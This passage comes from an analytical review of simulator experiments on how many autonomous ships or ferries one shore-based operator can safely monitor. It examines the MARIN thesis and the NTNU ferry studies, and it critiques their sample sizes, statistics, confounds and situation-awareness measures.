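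Kari and colleagues also changed the hypothesis. MUNIN's hypothesis was that one operator could monitor and control six ships. In their version, it is that the interface can be successfully implemented, and they expect operators to handle up to six ships if this is confirmed. A reader could easily conclude that MUNIN had tested the interface, found that it worked and so established the number six, although Kari and colleagues do say that more tests are needed. They cite the 2018 article for general points about autonomous ships and the role of shore control centres, but not for its findings on operators' performance.

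## The MARIN comparison of one, three and six ships

For his Leiden University thesis, Arholm had 13 men each watch one, three or six simulated ships, a comparison missing from MUNIN. He concludes in his abstract that the system "fails to support SA [situation awareness] for more than 1 vessel". His figures support a narrower claim, that the men with six ships felt busier and less aware than the men with one.

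Arholm mainly wanted to improve MARIN's first shore control centre, and the number of ships was only the last of his four research questions. MARIN was then building a simulation test bed for autonomous ships. *Elements of Smart Shipping* (van der Want and Hasselaar, 2019) describes it as a place to try out collision avoidance software and complete control systems in realistic traffic. Van der Want was one of Arholm's supervisors.

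### Thirteen men at five displays

The participants were three maritime students, three working mariners, three former mariners, two more former mariners who already knew MARIN's simulator software, and two men from the vessel traffic service at the Port of Rotterdam. They were randomised within each occupation, but the last two categories had only two people each to divide among three groups, so at least one group had nobody from the traffic service and at least one had nobody who already knew the software.

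Each man read a briefing beforehand, then had 30 minutes of explanation and 20 minutes of practice. Arholm told the participants that the ships would act by themselves to stay 1 nautical mile from other vessels, and that the company wanted them to keep to their planned routes as far as possible.

The desk had five displays in a layout based on MUNIN's:

- an electronic sea chart with the ships, their routes and nearby traffic
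- a radar
- a conning display for the selected ship
- a vessel status display, intended to report the technical condition of each ship
- a manual control window, where the operator could leave a ship on its route, set a new course and speed, or steer it directly

Technical difficulties reduced the status display to a coloured light that could turn red to indicate a fault, but the operator had to find out what the fault was. Arholm left out audible alarms and pop-up messages because he feared that people who could rely on alarms would stop looking for problems themselves. This made the task harder than MUNIN's, where participants had flags and still asked for sound alerts.

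### Three incidents and one quiet run

Each participant went through four 30-minute scenarios. Arholm always began with one in which nothing went wrong, to build trust in the automation, and randomised the order of the other three.

In scenario 2, an oncoming ship broke the collision rules by passing on the wrong side. In scenario 3, a fishing boat that had only just switched on its Automatic Identification System appeared on the chart close to one of the autonomous ships. In scenario 4, a rudder failed and the ship began to drift off course. The status display turned red, and the operator had to call an "engineer" to repair the rudder.

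Scenarios 2 and 3 required takeovers, which the MUNIN trials had not planned to test. No alarm warned of either danger, so the operator had to find it on the chart or the radar. Scenario 4 was nominally a handover, but the only signal was a silent change of colour.

The incident was the same whether a participant monitored one ship or six, so in principle only the number of ships varied, not the event load. But participants created additional events by leaving ships in manual control, mainly when they had several ships.

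### The results

The table gives group averages, with standard deviations in brackets. Both questionnaires used a scale from 1 to 5, and a higher awareness score means worse awareness.

| Measure | One ship (4 men) | Three ships (4 men) | Six ships (5 men) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload | 1.80 (0.46) | 2.58 (0.54) | 2.66 (0.26) |
| Self-rated awareness | 1.82 (0.40) | 2.55 (0.45) | 2.61 (0.41) |
| Response time, seconds | 36.9 (20.9) | 24.6 (28.9) | 51.6 (33.7), 4 men |
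| Closest point of approach, scenario 2, nautical miles | 0.50 (0.35) | 0.69 (0.39) | 0.58 (0.29) |
| Closest point of approach, scenario 3 | 0.11 (0.09) | 0.03 (0.05) | 0.02 (0.03) |
| Closest point of approach, scenario 4 | 0.29 (0.08) | 0.72 (0.39) | 0.35 (0.16) |

Arholm compared the groups with analysis of variance, which divides the variation between the group averages by the variation among people within the groups. The ratio is called F. The p value is the probability of an F at least as large as the one observed if ship count made no difference, and researchers usually call a result significant when p is below .05. Workload (F = 5.27, p = .027) and self-rated awareness (F = 4.48, p = .041) both differed significantly between the groups.

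These tests show only that the three groups were not all alike. When Arholm compared them in pairs, only the difference between one ship and six was significant (p = .038 for workload and .048 for awareness). He nevertheless writes that workload rises and awareness falls when a person monitors more than one ship.

He may be right. The averages for three ships are much closer to those for six than to those for one. Workload, for example, rises by 0.78 points from one ship to three and by 0.86 from one to six. Comparing one ship with three, using the published averages and Tukey's correction for multiple comparisons, gives p values of about .06 for workload and .08 for awareness. This is weak evidence of a difference, but it does not show that three ships are as easy to monitor as one.

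The data also can't establish that workload levels off between three ships and six. In the sample, workload was 0.08 points higher with six ships than with three, but the 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of true differences reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about −0.55 to 0.71. The true increase from three ships to six could therefore be almost as large as the increase observed from one to three.

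The word "fails" is a larger problem, because Arholm set no score beyond which workload would be too high or awareness too low. The averages for six ships, 2.66 and 2.61, are both on the favourable side of 3, the middle of the scale. An operator who gives such answers reports that the work was moderately demanding, but may have been perfectly able to do it.

Monitoring from the desk did not clearly succeed with one ship either. In scenario 3, the one-ship group passed the fishing boat at an average of 0.11 nautical miles, or about 200 metres, although the software was meant to keep a mile away. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) takes the view that current interfaces struggle to support effective monitoring of even one uncrewed vessel. The results for scenario 3 fit this view better than the idea that an operator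 can effectively monitor one ship but not two.

### What groups of four can detect

The men with three ships had the shortest average response time and those with six the longest, but the differences were not significant. Arholm reports this result as F(2, 11) = .918, p = .434. The second number in brackets, one of the two degrees of freedom, should be 9, because a missing recording from the six-ship group left 12 men, and 12 minus the three groups is 9. F(2, 9) gives the reported p value of .434, whereas F(2, 11) would give .428, so he seems to have done the calculation correctly but written it up wrongly.

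We can conclude little from a non-significant result when the groups are this small. Lakens (2022), in *Sample Size Justification*, lists a power analysis before the experiment as one way to choose the number of participants. Power is the probability that a study will give a significant result if a difference of a given size exists. Arholm reports no such analysis, but his standard deviations are enough to do one afterwards.

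The typical spread within the groups is the square root of the average of their three variances:

s = √[(20.89² + 28.88² + 33.65²) / 3] = 28.3 seconds

For two groups of four, the standard error of the difference between their averages is s × √(1/4 + 1/4), or 20.0 seconds. In a two-sided t-test on eight people, the difference is significant only if it is at least 2.447 standard errors, which is 49 seconds here. The largest difference Arholm found was 27 seconds.

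The true difference must be larger still for the experiment to have a good chance of detecting it. Researchers usually aim for 80 per cent power, which requires a true difference of 2.38 standard deviations with two groups of four.

| True difference between two ship counts | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|
| 27 seconds (the largest in the sample) | about 21 per cent |
| 45 seconds | about 47 per cent |
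| 60 seconds | about 70 per cent |
| 67 seconds | about 80 per cent |

If monitoring six ships instead of three really slowed people by 27 seconds, an experiment of this size would miss the effect about four times out of five. Arholm would have needed about 19 men in each group to detect it with 80 per cent power.

A difference of 67 seconds is also large in practical terms. At 12 knots a ship covers 0.22 nautical miles in that time, twice the average distance at which even the best group passed the fishing boat. The experiment could easily have failed to detect differences big enough to decide whether two vessels collide.

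If anything, the calculation sets the thresholds too low, because it allows for only one comparison between two groups. Correcting for three comparisons would raise them. The calculation also assumes that response times follow a bell curve. In scenario 4 the average was 54.9 seconds with a standard deviation of 76.3 seconds, and since a response time can't be negative, a few very slow responses must have pulled the average up.

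Arholm also never says which reaction ended the timing, or how he treated anyone who failed to respond. The average of the three group figures is 37.7 seconds, while the average of the three scenario figures (16.1, 65.4 and 54.9) is 45.5. The two averages would agree if both sets covered the same men and incidents. Some observations are probably missing from one set, and if those belong to men who responded late or never, the group averages in the first table are too low.

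### Passing distance and the groundings it left out

The closest points of approach did not differ significantly between the groups either. Arholm reports F(2, 12) = 1.873 and p = .220, after adjusting for the starting distances in scenarios 2 and 3. These degrees of freedom are also impossible, because with 13 men, three groups and two starting distances to adjust for, the second number can't exceed 8. Using 8 gives a p value of about .215, so the difference is still not significant.

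He points to an "inverted U" in the average passing distances, with the three-ship group's the greatest and the other two groups' similar. This would fit the idea that a person does best with a moderate number of ships. But the pattern depends almost entirely on scenario 4, a rudder failure in which the right response was to call the engineer rather than steer clear of another vessel. Without that scenario, the curve almost disappears, with averages of 0.31, 0.36 and 0.30 nautical miles for one, three and six ships.

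Scenario 3 is the better test because it left the least time to act. The one-ship group kept a distance of about 200 metres, compared with 56 metres for the three-ship group and 37 metres for the six-ship group. One would expect this order if extra ships delay the discovery of a sudden danger. However, an analysis of variance on the published figures, without correction for starting distance, gives a p value of about .10, so the pattern could easily be due to chance.

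All three distances are poor. Arholm writes that most participants ran aground or collided in this scenario, and that they generally responded too late to avoid the incident. With so many participants doing badly, adding ships could not make the results much worse.

Passing distance is also a weak measure of how well someone monitors a fleet because the simulator calculated it only for the ship in the planned incident. A participant with six ships could steer one safely past the fishing boat while another ran aground, and still score well. Arholm observed that every participant with more than one ship concentrated on a single ship for too long at some point, and that this led to many groundings and collisions. He does not say how many each group had. A count for each group would have shown more about the danger of monitoring many ships than any of the averages in the table, though it would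 need adjusting because a participant with six ships has more that can run aground.

### Why feeling aware did not mean sailing safely

The number of ships significantly affected only what the men reported about themselves. Arholm tested whether self-rated awareness tracked performance in scenario 3, using a partial correlation to remove the influence of starting distance. Awareness had no significant relation to the closest point of approach (r = .332, p = .365). A high score meant poor awareness, so the positive correlation means that men who felt less aware tended to pass a little further away.

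In that scenario, men who responded sooner did keep further from the fishing boat. Arholm gives the correlation between response time and passing distance as −.817 (p = .025) in his text but −.667 in his table. The p value fits −.667 if the calculation covered the 12 men with response times, whereas it would fit −.817 only if there were eight. The table is therefore probably right, which would make the correlation considerably weaker than the one in the text.

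Arholm found no such relation in scenarios 2 and 4. This weakens the evidence from scenario 3, because its p value of .025 would not meet the threshold of about .017 set by the usual correction for three tests. The result is still plausible, since a few seconds could decide whether the vessels collided in scenario 3 but made little difference in scenario 2, where the other ship was in view from the start and approached slowly.

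The men who felt more aware also thought they had performed better (r = .614, p = .025). Apparently, their general impression of how the session had gone influenced their answers to both questions.

The wording of the questionnaire explains much of the gap. Arholm took his awareness score from four questions:

- whether the man could concentrate on the other vessels during the incident or only on the one in trouble
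- how complicated the session was
- how much mental capacity he had to spare
- how much time he felt he had to solve the incident

None of these items measures whether the operator understood the situation. They resemble SART's items on demand and supply, and they overlap with NASA-TLX's questions on mental demand and time pressure. The awareness and workload scores therefore unsurprisingly had a correlation of .937, so one accounts for 88 per cent of the variation in the other. The two significant findings in the thesis probably reflect the same effect.

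In other experiments, awareness and workload are less closely related. Endsley, Dixon and colleagues (2024), in *Divergence in situation awareness and workload*, had people operate unmanned vehicles on an inspection task. Awareness fell by about 20 per cent as workload rose, but 30 per cent of the participants showed no correlation between the two on either workload measure. In *The effects of a dual task on gaze behavior*, pilots with few flying hours flew a simulator with and without a second task. The second task raised the SART score for demand from 6.3 to 10.7 and also raised the score for supply, but the score for understanding did not change significantly. Arholm's four questions thus cover demand and supply, which rose when the pilots were busier, but not understanding.

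His first question also makes it harder to compare the groups with different ship counts. During an incident, a man with six ships had five others to monitor, but a man with one ship had none unless he took "other vessels" to mean passing traffic. Some of the difference between the groups may therefore come from the question rather than the men's awareness. Awareness was significantly better in the first scenario than in scenarios 3 and 4, but this result is also hard to interpret because three of the four questions refer to an incident and the first scenario had none.

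Moens, Lydon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Situation Awareness*, found the same gap well beyond shipping when they examined 14 systematic reviews covering more than 477 studies. Most of the studies that compared SART with tests of what people knew found no significant correlation. One explanation they report is that self-ratings reflect confidence and workload more than awareness, and another is that people who succeed may rate their awareness higher afterwards.

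They recommend SAGAT, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, which pauses the simulation to question the operator. Arholm decided against it, partly because earlier studies at MARIN had found it too intrusive. Some of the reviews agree with MARIN, but one found no harm to performance or workload in any of the 11 studies that had looked for it. Pausing scenario 3 could have shown whether an operator with six ships knew that a fishing boat had appeared.

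### The eye-tracking data

Arholm planned to measure awareness objectively with eye-trackers, which participants wore or sat in front of. He meant to calculate how often they looked at the relevant parts of the displays and how orderly their gaze was. He used response time instead because he permanently lost two recordings while transferring the files, the others varied too much in length for statistical tests, and the software could not export the path of the gaze from one display to the next.

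The recordings still showed roughly where the participants looked. About 70 per cent of their looks were at the sea chart, whatever the number of ships. They looked least at the status display, even in scenario 4, where it showed the only alarm. The display was in the bottom right-hand corner of the left monitor, and most participants noticed its red light late. They said they had discovered the fault from the chart or the radar. A silent alarm outside the operator's line of sight is therefore of little use, and the long response times in scenario 4 were probably due more to the alarm's position than to the number of ships.

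### What went wrong at the desk

The participants gave the desk an average of 68.65 out of 100 on the System Usability Scale, a ten-question survey. Arholm cites 68 as the industry average and 80 as the standard to aim for. The three groups' scores did not differ significantly, but their accounts of what went wrong show that several faults were worse with more ships.

The most dangerous problem was what Arholm calls ship confusion. When an operator selected a ship on the status display, the radar and the conning display switched to it, but the manual control window did not. Some participants then took control of the wrong ship, and at least one ship ran aground as a result. Seven participants complained about this, nearly all of whom had more than one ship. One said, "One-click should change all of them, so you don't forget." Man had described a similar mistake at Warnemünde.

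The desk also made it hard to see which ships were under manual control, because the operator had to check them one by one. Three participants let a ship go off course because they had forgotten or not realised that it was in manual mode, and two of those ships ran aground. Twice in the quiet first scenario, a participant with six ships slowed one by hand, turned to the others, and later found that it had grounded. Six participants asked for a way to change a ship's speed without taking it off its automatic route, which would remove the need for this risky manoeuvre.

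All the participants wanted to know what the software was about to do. They had been told about the safety distance of 1 nautical mile, but when another ship approached, they couldn't tell whether the software had detected it. In scenario 2, only two participants waited long enough for the autonomous ship to act, and the rest took over first. An operator who takes over every time another ship approaches gains little from the automation, and with six ships will soon run out of time. Some participants did try to steer almost all their ships by remote control.

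Checking the closest point of approach took eight clicks, though several operators considered it the most important information on the desk. One operator kept windows open on his sea chart to show it for different vessels, and they took up much of the screen even though he had only one ship to monitor.

Because of these faults, the experiment can't show whether a better desk would allow one person to monitor more ships. Some participants thought it would, and Arholm recommends building future systems for more than one ship. Other conditions of the experiment may have made the task easier than real work. Most participants found the traffic too light, and many still distrusted the autopilot, which probably kept them alert.

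Boredom is another reason for Arholm's recommendation. The men monitoring one ship tapped their fingers, whistled and took phone calls, which he did not see in the other groups. Four participants said they could not do the job for more than an hour. However, he did not measure boredom, and 30-minute runs are too short to show how it affects detection over a whole shift.

When asked how many ships one person could safely monitor, the men gave answers from two to more than ten. Those who had monitored one ship generally said two to four, those with three ships said three or four, and those with six mostly named a number below six. The most common answer was four, but only three men gave it, and nobody had monitored four ships in the experiment.

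## The NTNU experiment with one or three autonomous ferries

At the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) in Trondheim, Veitch and colleagues had 32 people monitor either one or three simulated passenger ferries, and those with three performed worse. With 16 people in each group, this comparison is much stronger than the one at MARIN, where each group had four or five men. But the participants with three ferries also had more traffic to watch, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from the number of ferries.

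Each participant had to step in twice, first in a handover and then in a takeover. Veitch and colleagues (2024) cover both. In *Analysis of human errors in human-autonomy collaboration in autonomous ships operations*, Cheng, Veitch and colleagues (2024) focus on a collision scenario from the same experiment and use it to estimate how likely operators are to make particular errors.

### The ferry, the desk and the participants

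The simulated ferry is a copy of milliAmpere2, an autonomous ferry that NTNU developed between 2019 and 2021 to carry passengers across a 100-metre canal in Trondheim. NTNU tested the real ferry during three weeks of operation in 2022. The simulated ferry has the same shape and inertia, is 8.4 metres long and moves at 3 knots, so it takes a little over a minute to cross.

The experiment runs in a simulator called Gemini. NTNU's *Does an autonomous ferry need a captain* explains that the university's Shore Control Lab builds on Gemini with Unity, software for making video games. Hanssen (2022), in *Developing a video game for research and prototyping of unmanned maritime vessels*, describes what was probably the same simulator or an early version of it. He found that game design helped participants feel like remote operators, but warned that too much attention to the game could make a research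 simulator less accurate. Veitch's doctoral thesis, *Designing for Land-based Control of Autonomous Vessels* (2023), which includes the experiment as its fourth paper, describes the lab as a full-scale prototype of a shore control centre.

The operator's display combined three views:

- an overview of the canal, with pink marks for ordinary boats and green marks for the autonomous ferries
- a close-up of the water around each ferry, with its heading and its ports of departure and destination
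- a main view for steering one ferry, with its speed and a column of messages from the automation

A participant with one ferry could stay in the main view throughout. With three, the participant had to switch the main view between them, work out from the close-ups whether any was in danger, and decide which to deal with first. Participants used a control panel to switch a ferry from automatic to manual control and a joystick to set its course and speed.

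Sixteen participants were navigators and 16 were gamers, people who regularly play computer or console games. In total there were 27 men and five women, aged 18 to 65. All the navigators had a valid Norwegian licence, and 11 had the highest class, which allows the holder to serve as master of a ship of any size. Probably few of the navigators were used to a vessel as small as the ferry, but as a group they were better qualified for work at sea than Arholm's participants, who were a mix of students, former mariners and traffic controllers.

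### Five factors and 32 combinations

The researchers varied five factors, each with two settings. Cheng and colleagues use different names for most of them because they chose terms from research on human error in nuclear and other industrial plants.

| Factor | Settings | Name in Cheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Skillset | Gamer or navigator | Experience |
| Monitoring time before the incident | 5 or 30 minutes | Boredom |
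| Number of vessels | One or three | Task complexity |
| Available time | 20 or 60 seconds | Available time |
| Decision support | Present or absent | Pre-warning |

The obvious way to assign 32 participants to the 32 combinations is to run each combination once, and the known numbers fit this design. The four factors other than participant background have 16 combinations, so each of the 16 navigators could have had a different one, as could each of the 16 gamers. The record for the public data, *Dataset for: Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels* (Veitch, 2023), lists 32 trials with one participant each.

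If each combination ran once, the design was balanced, so the effects of the other four factors cancel out in the comparison between one ferry and three. Suppose having 20 seconds instead of 60 raises everyone's error score by 10 points. Half of the people in each group had 20 seconds, so both averages rise by 5 points and the difference between them stays the same.

The factorial design also needs fewer participants. Testing one factor at a time with the same precision would have required a baseline group of 16 and another group of 16 for each of the five factors, or 96 people in total. It would also have shown the effect of ship count only under the baseline conditions, for instance for navigators with 60 seconds and decision support. The factorial design averages that effect over gamers and navigators, short and long times, and the other conditions tested.

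The gain in precision over the MARIN experiment is easy to calculate. If σ is the typical spread among people working under the same conditions, the standard error of the difference between two groups of 16 is

σ × √(1/16 + 1/16) = 0.35σ

The standard error of the difference between two groups of four is 0.71σ, twice that for two groups of 16. With 16 people per group, an experiment has an 80 per cent chance of finding a significant effect if the true difference is about one standard deviation, compared with 2.4 for groups of four. If response times varied as much as they did at MARIN, these differences would be about 29 and 67 seconds.

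This calculation treats the 32 sessions as fully randomised, but Cheng and colleagues describe a split-plot design, in which researchers keep a hard-to-change factor at one setting for a whole batch of sessions and vary the others within the batch. Differences between batches, such as a change in how staff explain the task, then add to the uncertainty about the hard-to-change factor's effect. If the number of ferries was one of those factors, the estimate of its effect would be less precise than calculated.

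Because the experiment tested only one and three ferries, it also can't show a curved relationship between the number of ferries and performance. If participants did best with two ferries and equally badly with one and three, the estimated effect would be zero.

### One session, from quiet monitoring to the second boat

Each session began with training on the simulator. The participant then watched one or three ferries cross back and forth automatically for either 5 or 30 minutes. Cheng and colleagues chose these times because earlier research suggested that people stay alert for the first 5 minutes but may lose vigilance after 20 to 30.

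The collision scenario that Cheng and colleagues analyse appears to be the takeover, which came after the handover, since it involves a danger that the ferry can't handle. The ferry meets a 7-metre boat travelling along the canal at about 5 knots. When the boat is 40 metres away, the ferry detects it and gradually slows to a stop to let it pass. But the ferry is now in the path of a second boat, which will hit it unless the operator takes control.

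The incident is well designed for studying automation bias, because the ferry seems to be dealing with the traffic. An operator who sees it slow down for the first boat may reasonably conclude that it has the situation under control and look elsewhere, especially when monitoring three ferries.

The researchers set the available time to 20 or 60 seconds by changing where the second boat started. At 5 knots, a boat covers 51 metres in 20 seconds and 154 metres in 60, so it left its berth at one of these distances from the point where it would hit the ferry. They chose the two times after trying the scenario on volunteers, which doesn't establish whether such times are realistic for larger ships. A boat that starts 154 metres away gives the operator more time but is also less obviously a threat at first, so someone who notices it immediately may sensibly wait to see where it is going.

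Cheng and colleagues describe decision support as a request to take control, which appeared in a yellow box in the main view when the ferry faced more boats than it could handle. With support switched off, participants received no request. In this field, taking control after such a request is called a handover, and only taking control without one is a true takeover. The effect of decision support in this scenario is therefore close to the difference between a handover and a takeover.

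The comparison of decision support is also fairer than the one between the session's two incidents. Everyone did the handover before the takeover, so by the second incident they had more practice and good reason to expect trouble. If takeovers went badly, practice may have made the difference from handovers look smaller than it is. The comparison of decision support avoids this problem because it is between people at the same point in the session.

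### What counted as a timely takeover

The simulator recorded the position, speed and heading of every vessel five times a second. Cheng and colleagues measured the time from when the second boat left its berth to when the participant switched the ferry from automatic to manual. They called the takeover timely if this interval was shorter than the available time, and untimely if it was longer, in which case the boats collided.

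This definition is much clearer than Arholm's, which left out which reaction ended the timing. But switching to manual shows only that the operator has decided to intervene. An operator who takes control at the first sign of any boat will have a very short takeover time without necessarily understanding the danger. This strategy is much easier with one ferry than with three, so some of the difference between the groups might reflect caution rather than awareness.

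The researchers also rated a takeover as adequate if the ferry and the other boat were more than 15.4 metres apart when the participant took control. This minimum safe distance is the combined length of the two boats. A boat at 5 knots covers it in six seconds, so once the ferry has stopped, an operator with a 20-second window has to take control within about 14 seconds for the takeover to be adequate, and one with a 60-second window has about 54 seconds.

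For the manoeuvre that followed, they found the shortest distance to each boat and rated the situation good if both distances exceeded the minimum, moderate if one did, and bad if neither did. The two ratings overlap, because the shortest distance after the takeover can't be greater than the distance at the moment of the takeover. Anyone whose takeover was inadequate therefore couldn't get a good rating for the manoeuvre, however well they steered. A takeover could also be inadequate just because the first boat was close at that moment, even though the ferry had stopped to let it pass.

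Two further measures came from interviews, in which the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed the danger beforehand and whether they had followed a strategy for avoiding it. Hindsight could bias both answers, because a person who has just avoided or caused a collision knows there was a danger and may wrongly remember having seen it coming.

### How much difference three ferries made

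Veitch and colleagues report that, across the whole experiment, performance was lower with three vessels, with less time available, and without decision support. Cheng and colleagues found that the same three factors each had a significant effect on takeover time in the collision scenario. They rank available time as the most important, followed by task complexity (which includes the number of ferries) and then the warning.

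Neither gamers nor navigators did better overall. Monitoring for 30 minutes instead of 5 affected boredom but made only a minor difference to performance.

With two groups of 16, a difference reaches the 5 per cent threshold only if it is at least about 0.7 standard deviations. The result for three ferries was significant, so the observed effect on takeover time was probably at least that large. The 95 per cent confidence interval would extend about 0.7 standard deviations on either side, so an observed effect of 0.8, for example, would be compatible with a true effect of anything from 0.1 to 1.5. That range runs from having three ferries instead of one hardly affecting takeover time to the typical person with three ferries responding more slowly than about 93 per cent of people with one.

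The ranking of the three factors is less certain than the finding that each had an effect. In a balanced design of this size, the difference between two effects has a standard error of about half a standard deviation, so we could be confident of their order only if one exceeded the other by about a full standard deviation.

The order of the factors also depends on which settings the researchers compared. If they had compared 40 seconds with 60, available time would probably have mattered less, and if they had compared one ferry with six, ship count might have mattered more. The experiment therefore doesn't show that centres should worry about time first and the number of ships second.

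Available time also has an advantage in the ranking because of how the researchers defined a timely takeover. If an operator always needs 30 seconds to notice the second boat and take control, the takeover is timely with a 60-second window but late with a 20-second window, even though the operator behaves the same way. Such an effect shows that some people need more than 20 seconds, but not that time pressure makes them work worse. Ship count and the warning don't have this advantage, because they change a person's chances only by changing what the person does.

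The evidence for an effect of ship count is weaker for the handover. The overall finding of lower performance with three vessels combines the two incidents, while the significant effect on takeover time comes only from the collision scenario. Extra ferries would probably do less harm in a handover, because the automation's alert shortens the operator's search for the problem. They could still do some harm, since the operator has to switch the main view to the right ferry and understand what is happening around it.

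Other researchers can check this with the dataset, which Veitch released without copyright restrictions. It contains the raw data for both incidents, from which they can measure performance and reaction time. For each incident, they can subtract the average for the 16 people with one ferry from the average for the 16 with three and calculate a confidence interval for the difference. A difference in seconds would be more useful than a p value to someone planning a centre, who could compare it with the time their own ships would need.

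### More ferries came with more traffic

Veitch and colleagues name the factor "number of vessels", but traffic also differed between the two conditions. According to Cheng and colleagues, participants with one ferry monitored light traffic of fewer than ten boats, while those with three monitored heavy traffic of 15. The number of ferries was therefore confounded with the amount of traffic.

The factorial design does not prevent this problem. No participant monitored three ferries in light traffic or one ferry in heavy traffic, so the data cannot separate the effect of the number of ferries from the effect of traffic.

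Traffic alone could plausibly have slowed the operators down. With 15 boats on the overview, they had more marks to check, and the important one was harder to pick out. Heavier traffic may also have given them more events to deal with, because the ferries can handle one boat on a collision course but need the operator when there are two. Each additional boat makes that situation more likely, even if the planned incident is the same for everyone.

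Testing more ships and more traffic together is reasonable when the ships are in different waters, where each additional ship usually gives the operator more traffic to watch. It is less reasonable for three ferries in one canal, because the number of leisure boats there doesn't depend on how many operators the ferry company employs. A company deciding how many to employ needs to know what happens when the same operator gets two more ferries in the same traffic. To find out, the researchers would have needed to run the one-ferry condition with 15 boats as well.

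Some of the effect probably comes from the number of ferries. With one ferry, the ferry in danger was always available in the main view. With three, a participant who divided the time equally between them would have the ferry in danger in the main view only a third of the time. Otherwise, the participant would have to notice the danger in a smaller picture and then select that ferry, which takes time in any traffic. A better display could shorten these steps, for example by bringing the ferry in danger into the main view automatically.

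### Three ferries with 20 seconds to act

The most important combination for safety is three ferries with only 20 seconds available, and the average effect of ship count may conceal the effect in that case. If monitoring three ferries delays everyone by 10 seconds, an operator who would need 15 seconds with one ferry needs 25 with three. That delay causes a collision when 20 seconds are available but is harmless when 60 are. Ship count can therefore affect safety much more when time is short, even if the delay is the same in both cases. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on the setting of another.

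The experiment is much worse at detecting interactions than at detecting average effects. These two sets of invented results show why. In both, two of the 16 people monitoring one ferry take over too late, compared with eight of the 16 monitoring three.

| Late takeovers | One ferry, 60 seconds | Three ferries, 60 seconds | One ferry, 20 seconds | Three ferries, 20 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
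| Case A | 0 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Case B | 0 of 8 | 1 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

In case A, monitoring three ferries instead of one leads to three additional failures among eight people, whatever the available time. In case B, it leads to one additional failure with 60 seconds and five with 20. A centre that could guarantee its operators 60 seconds might therefore accept three ferries in case B but not in case A, even though the two cases differ in the performance of only four people.

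The same weakness appears if one measures the delay in seconds. To test whether three ferries slow people more when time is short, one calculates the slowdown among the 16 people with 20 seconds, does the same for the 16 with 60, and subtracts. Each slowdown compares eight people with eight, and the final difference has a standard error of

σ × √(4/8) = 0.71σ

This is twice the standard error of the average effect of ship count. The experiment would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between the two slowdowns only if that difference were about two standard deviations. Estimating the difference as precisely as the average effect would take four times as many participants, or 128.

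If each combination ran only once, no two people worked under identical conditions, so the researchers could not directly measure how much people differ for reasons unrelated to the five factors. The usual solution is to assume that interactions among three or more factors are negligible and to treat any variation they seem to produce as noise. This is often reasonable, but in this experiment three ferries, 20 seconds and no warning may well be worse together than their separate effects would suggest.

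The researchers changed how they reported interactions between factors, which is a reason for caution. In the abstract of a 2023 preprint, Veitch and colleagues wrote that skill influenced performance in combination with multitasking (their name then for ship count) and decision support, "favoring gamers". They also reported that monitoring time mattered in combination with time pressure. In the abstract of the published article, they did not mention any interaction involving skill and wrote that neither group excelled over the other. Cheng and colleagues still report the interaction between monitoring time and time pressure, and conclude that boredom had a significant effect only in combination with available time.

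Reviewers may have asked for a more cautious summary, or the researchers may have changed the analysis. Interactions found in such a small experiment are unreliable. Five factors form ten pairs, and if none of them interacted, testing each pair at the 5 per cent level would give about a 40 per cent chance of at least one false positive. Neither abstract mentions an interaction between ship count and available time, but the results are so imprecise that this is weak evidence that monitoring three ferries instead of one is equally harmful whether an operator has 20 seconds or 60.

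### From 32 people to error probabilities

Cheng and colleagues wanted to estimate how often operators would make a given mistake, as well as find which factors mattered. Engineers who assess the risks of a nuclear plant usually get such estimates from accident records or expert judgement. Autonomous ships have hardly any accident records, so the researchers used the simulator results.

The researchers built a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows connect causes to effects and each effect has a table of probabilities. They drew an arrow wherever the analysis of variance gave a p value below .05. Takeover time, for instance, had arrows from available time, task complexity and warning. They estimated each probability by counting. If n of the N people who worked under some combination of conditions took over too late, the probability of a late takeover was set to n/N.

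The method is transparent, and it makes sense to use experimental data when there is nothing better, but each estimate is based on very few people. Three factors with two settings each give eight combinations, so a balanced experiment has four people per combination. An estimate from four people can only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent. If two of the four are late, the estimate is 50 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 7 to 93 per cent. If none is late, the estimate is zero, though the data are compatible with a failure rate of up to 53 per cent, by the same calculation as for MUNIN's trials.

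The researchers acknowledge that they had limited data, and present the network partly as a method that others can extend. That seems the best way to use it. A company could add results from its own simulator to make the estimates more precise, but it shouldn't use the present network's error probabilities in a safety case for a real ferry.

They also left two kinds of error out of the experimental analysis: failing to monitor the screens and missing an alarm. They assumed that neither would happen because they had told participants to keep watching and had made sure that everyone could see and hear the takeover request. These assumptions keep the analysis of a short test manageable, but these are the errors one would most expect from an operator who is bored or has several ships to monitor. Participants in the MUNIN trials did miss alarms, and in *Gorillas on a boat* (2023), half of the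 32 people monitoring NTNU's simulated ferries failed to notice an unexpected passenger. If such lapses are common in ordinary work, the error probabilities from the collision scenario are too low, and the minor effect of a 30-minute wait is weak evidence of how operators would perform in the fifth hour of a shift.

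## The unexpected passenger that half the operators missed

In *Gorillas on a boat*, Veitch and his NTNU colleague Ole Andreas Alsos describe putting a gorilla among the passengers of a simulated autonomous ferry. Of the 32 people supervising the ferry, 16 did not report the gorilla, although eye tracking showed that 12 of those 16 had looked straight at it. Psychologists call it inattentional blindness when people concentrating on one thing fail to notice something else in plain view.

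### The gorilla and the woman with the umbrella

The idea for the test comes from a famous psychology experiment. In *But Did You See the Gorilla?*, Simons describes how he and his colleagues asked people to watch a video and count the passes between three basketball players in white shirts. After about 30 seconds, a woman in a gorilla suit walked into the scene, faced the camera, thumped her chest and left. Half the viewers missed her, including some who had looked right at her.

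*Gorillas in our midst* (Simons and Chabris, 1999) found that people were less likely to notice the unexpected object when the counting task was harder. Noticing also depended on how similar the object was to the other things on the screen. Its distance from what people were watching made no apparent difference, which suggests that people attend to objects rather than areas of the screen. If this holds for ferry operators, they can miss a danger right beside the boat they are tracking.

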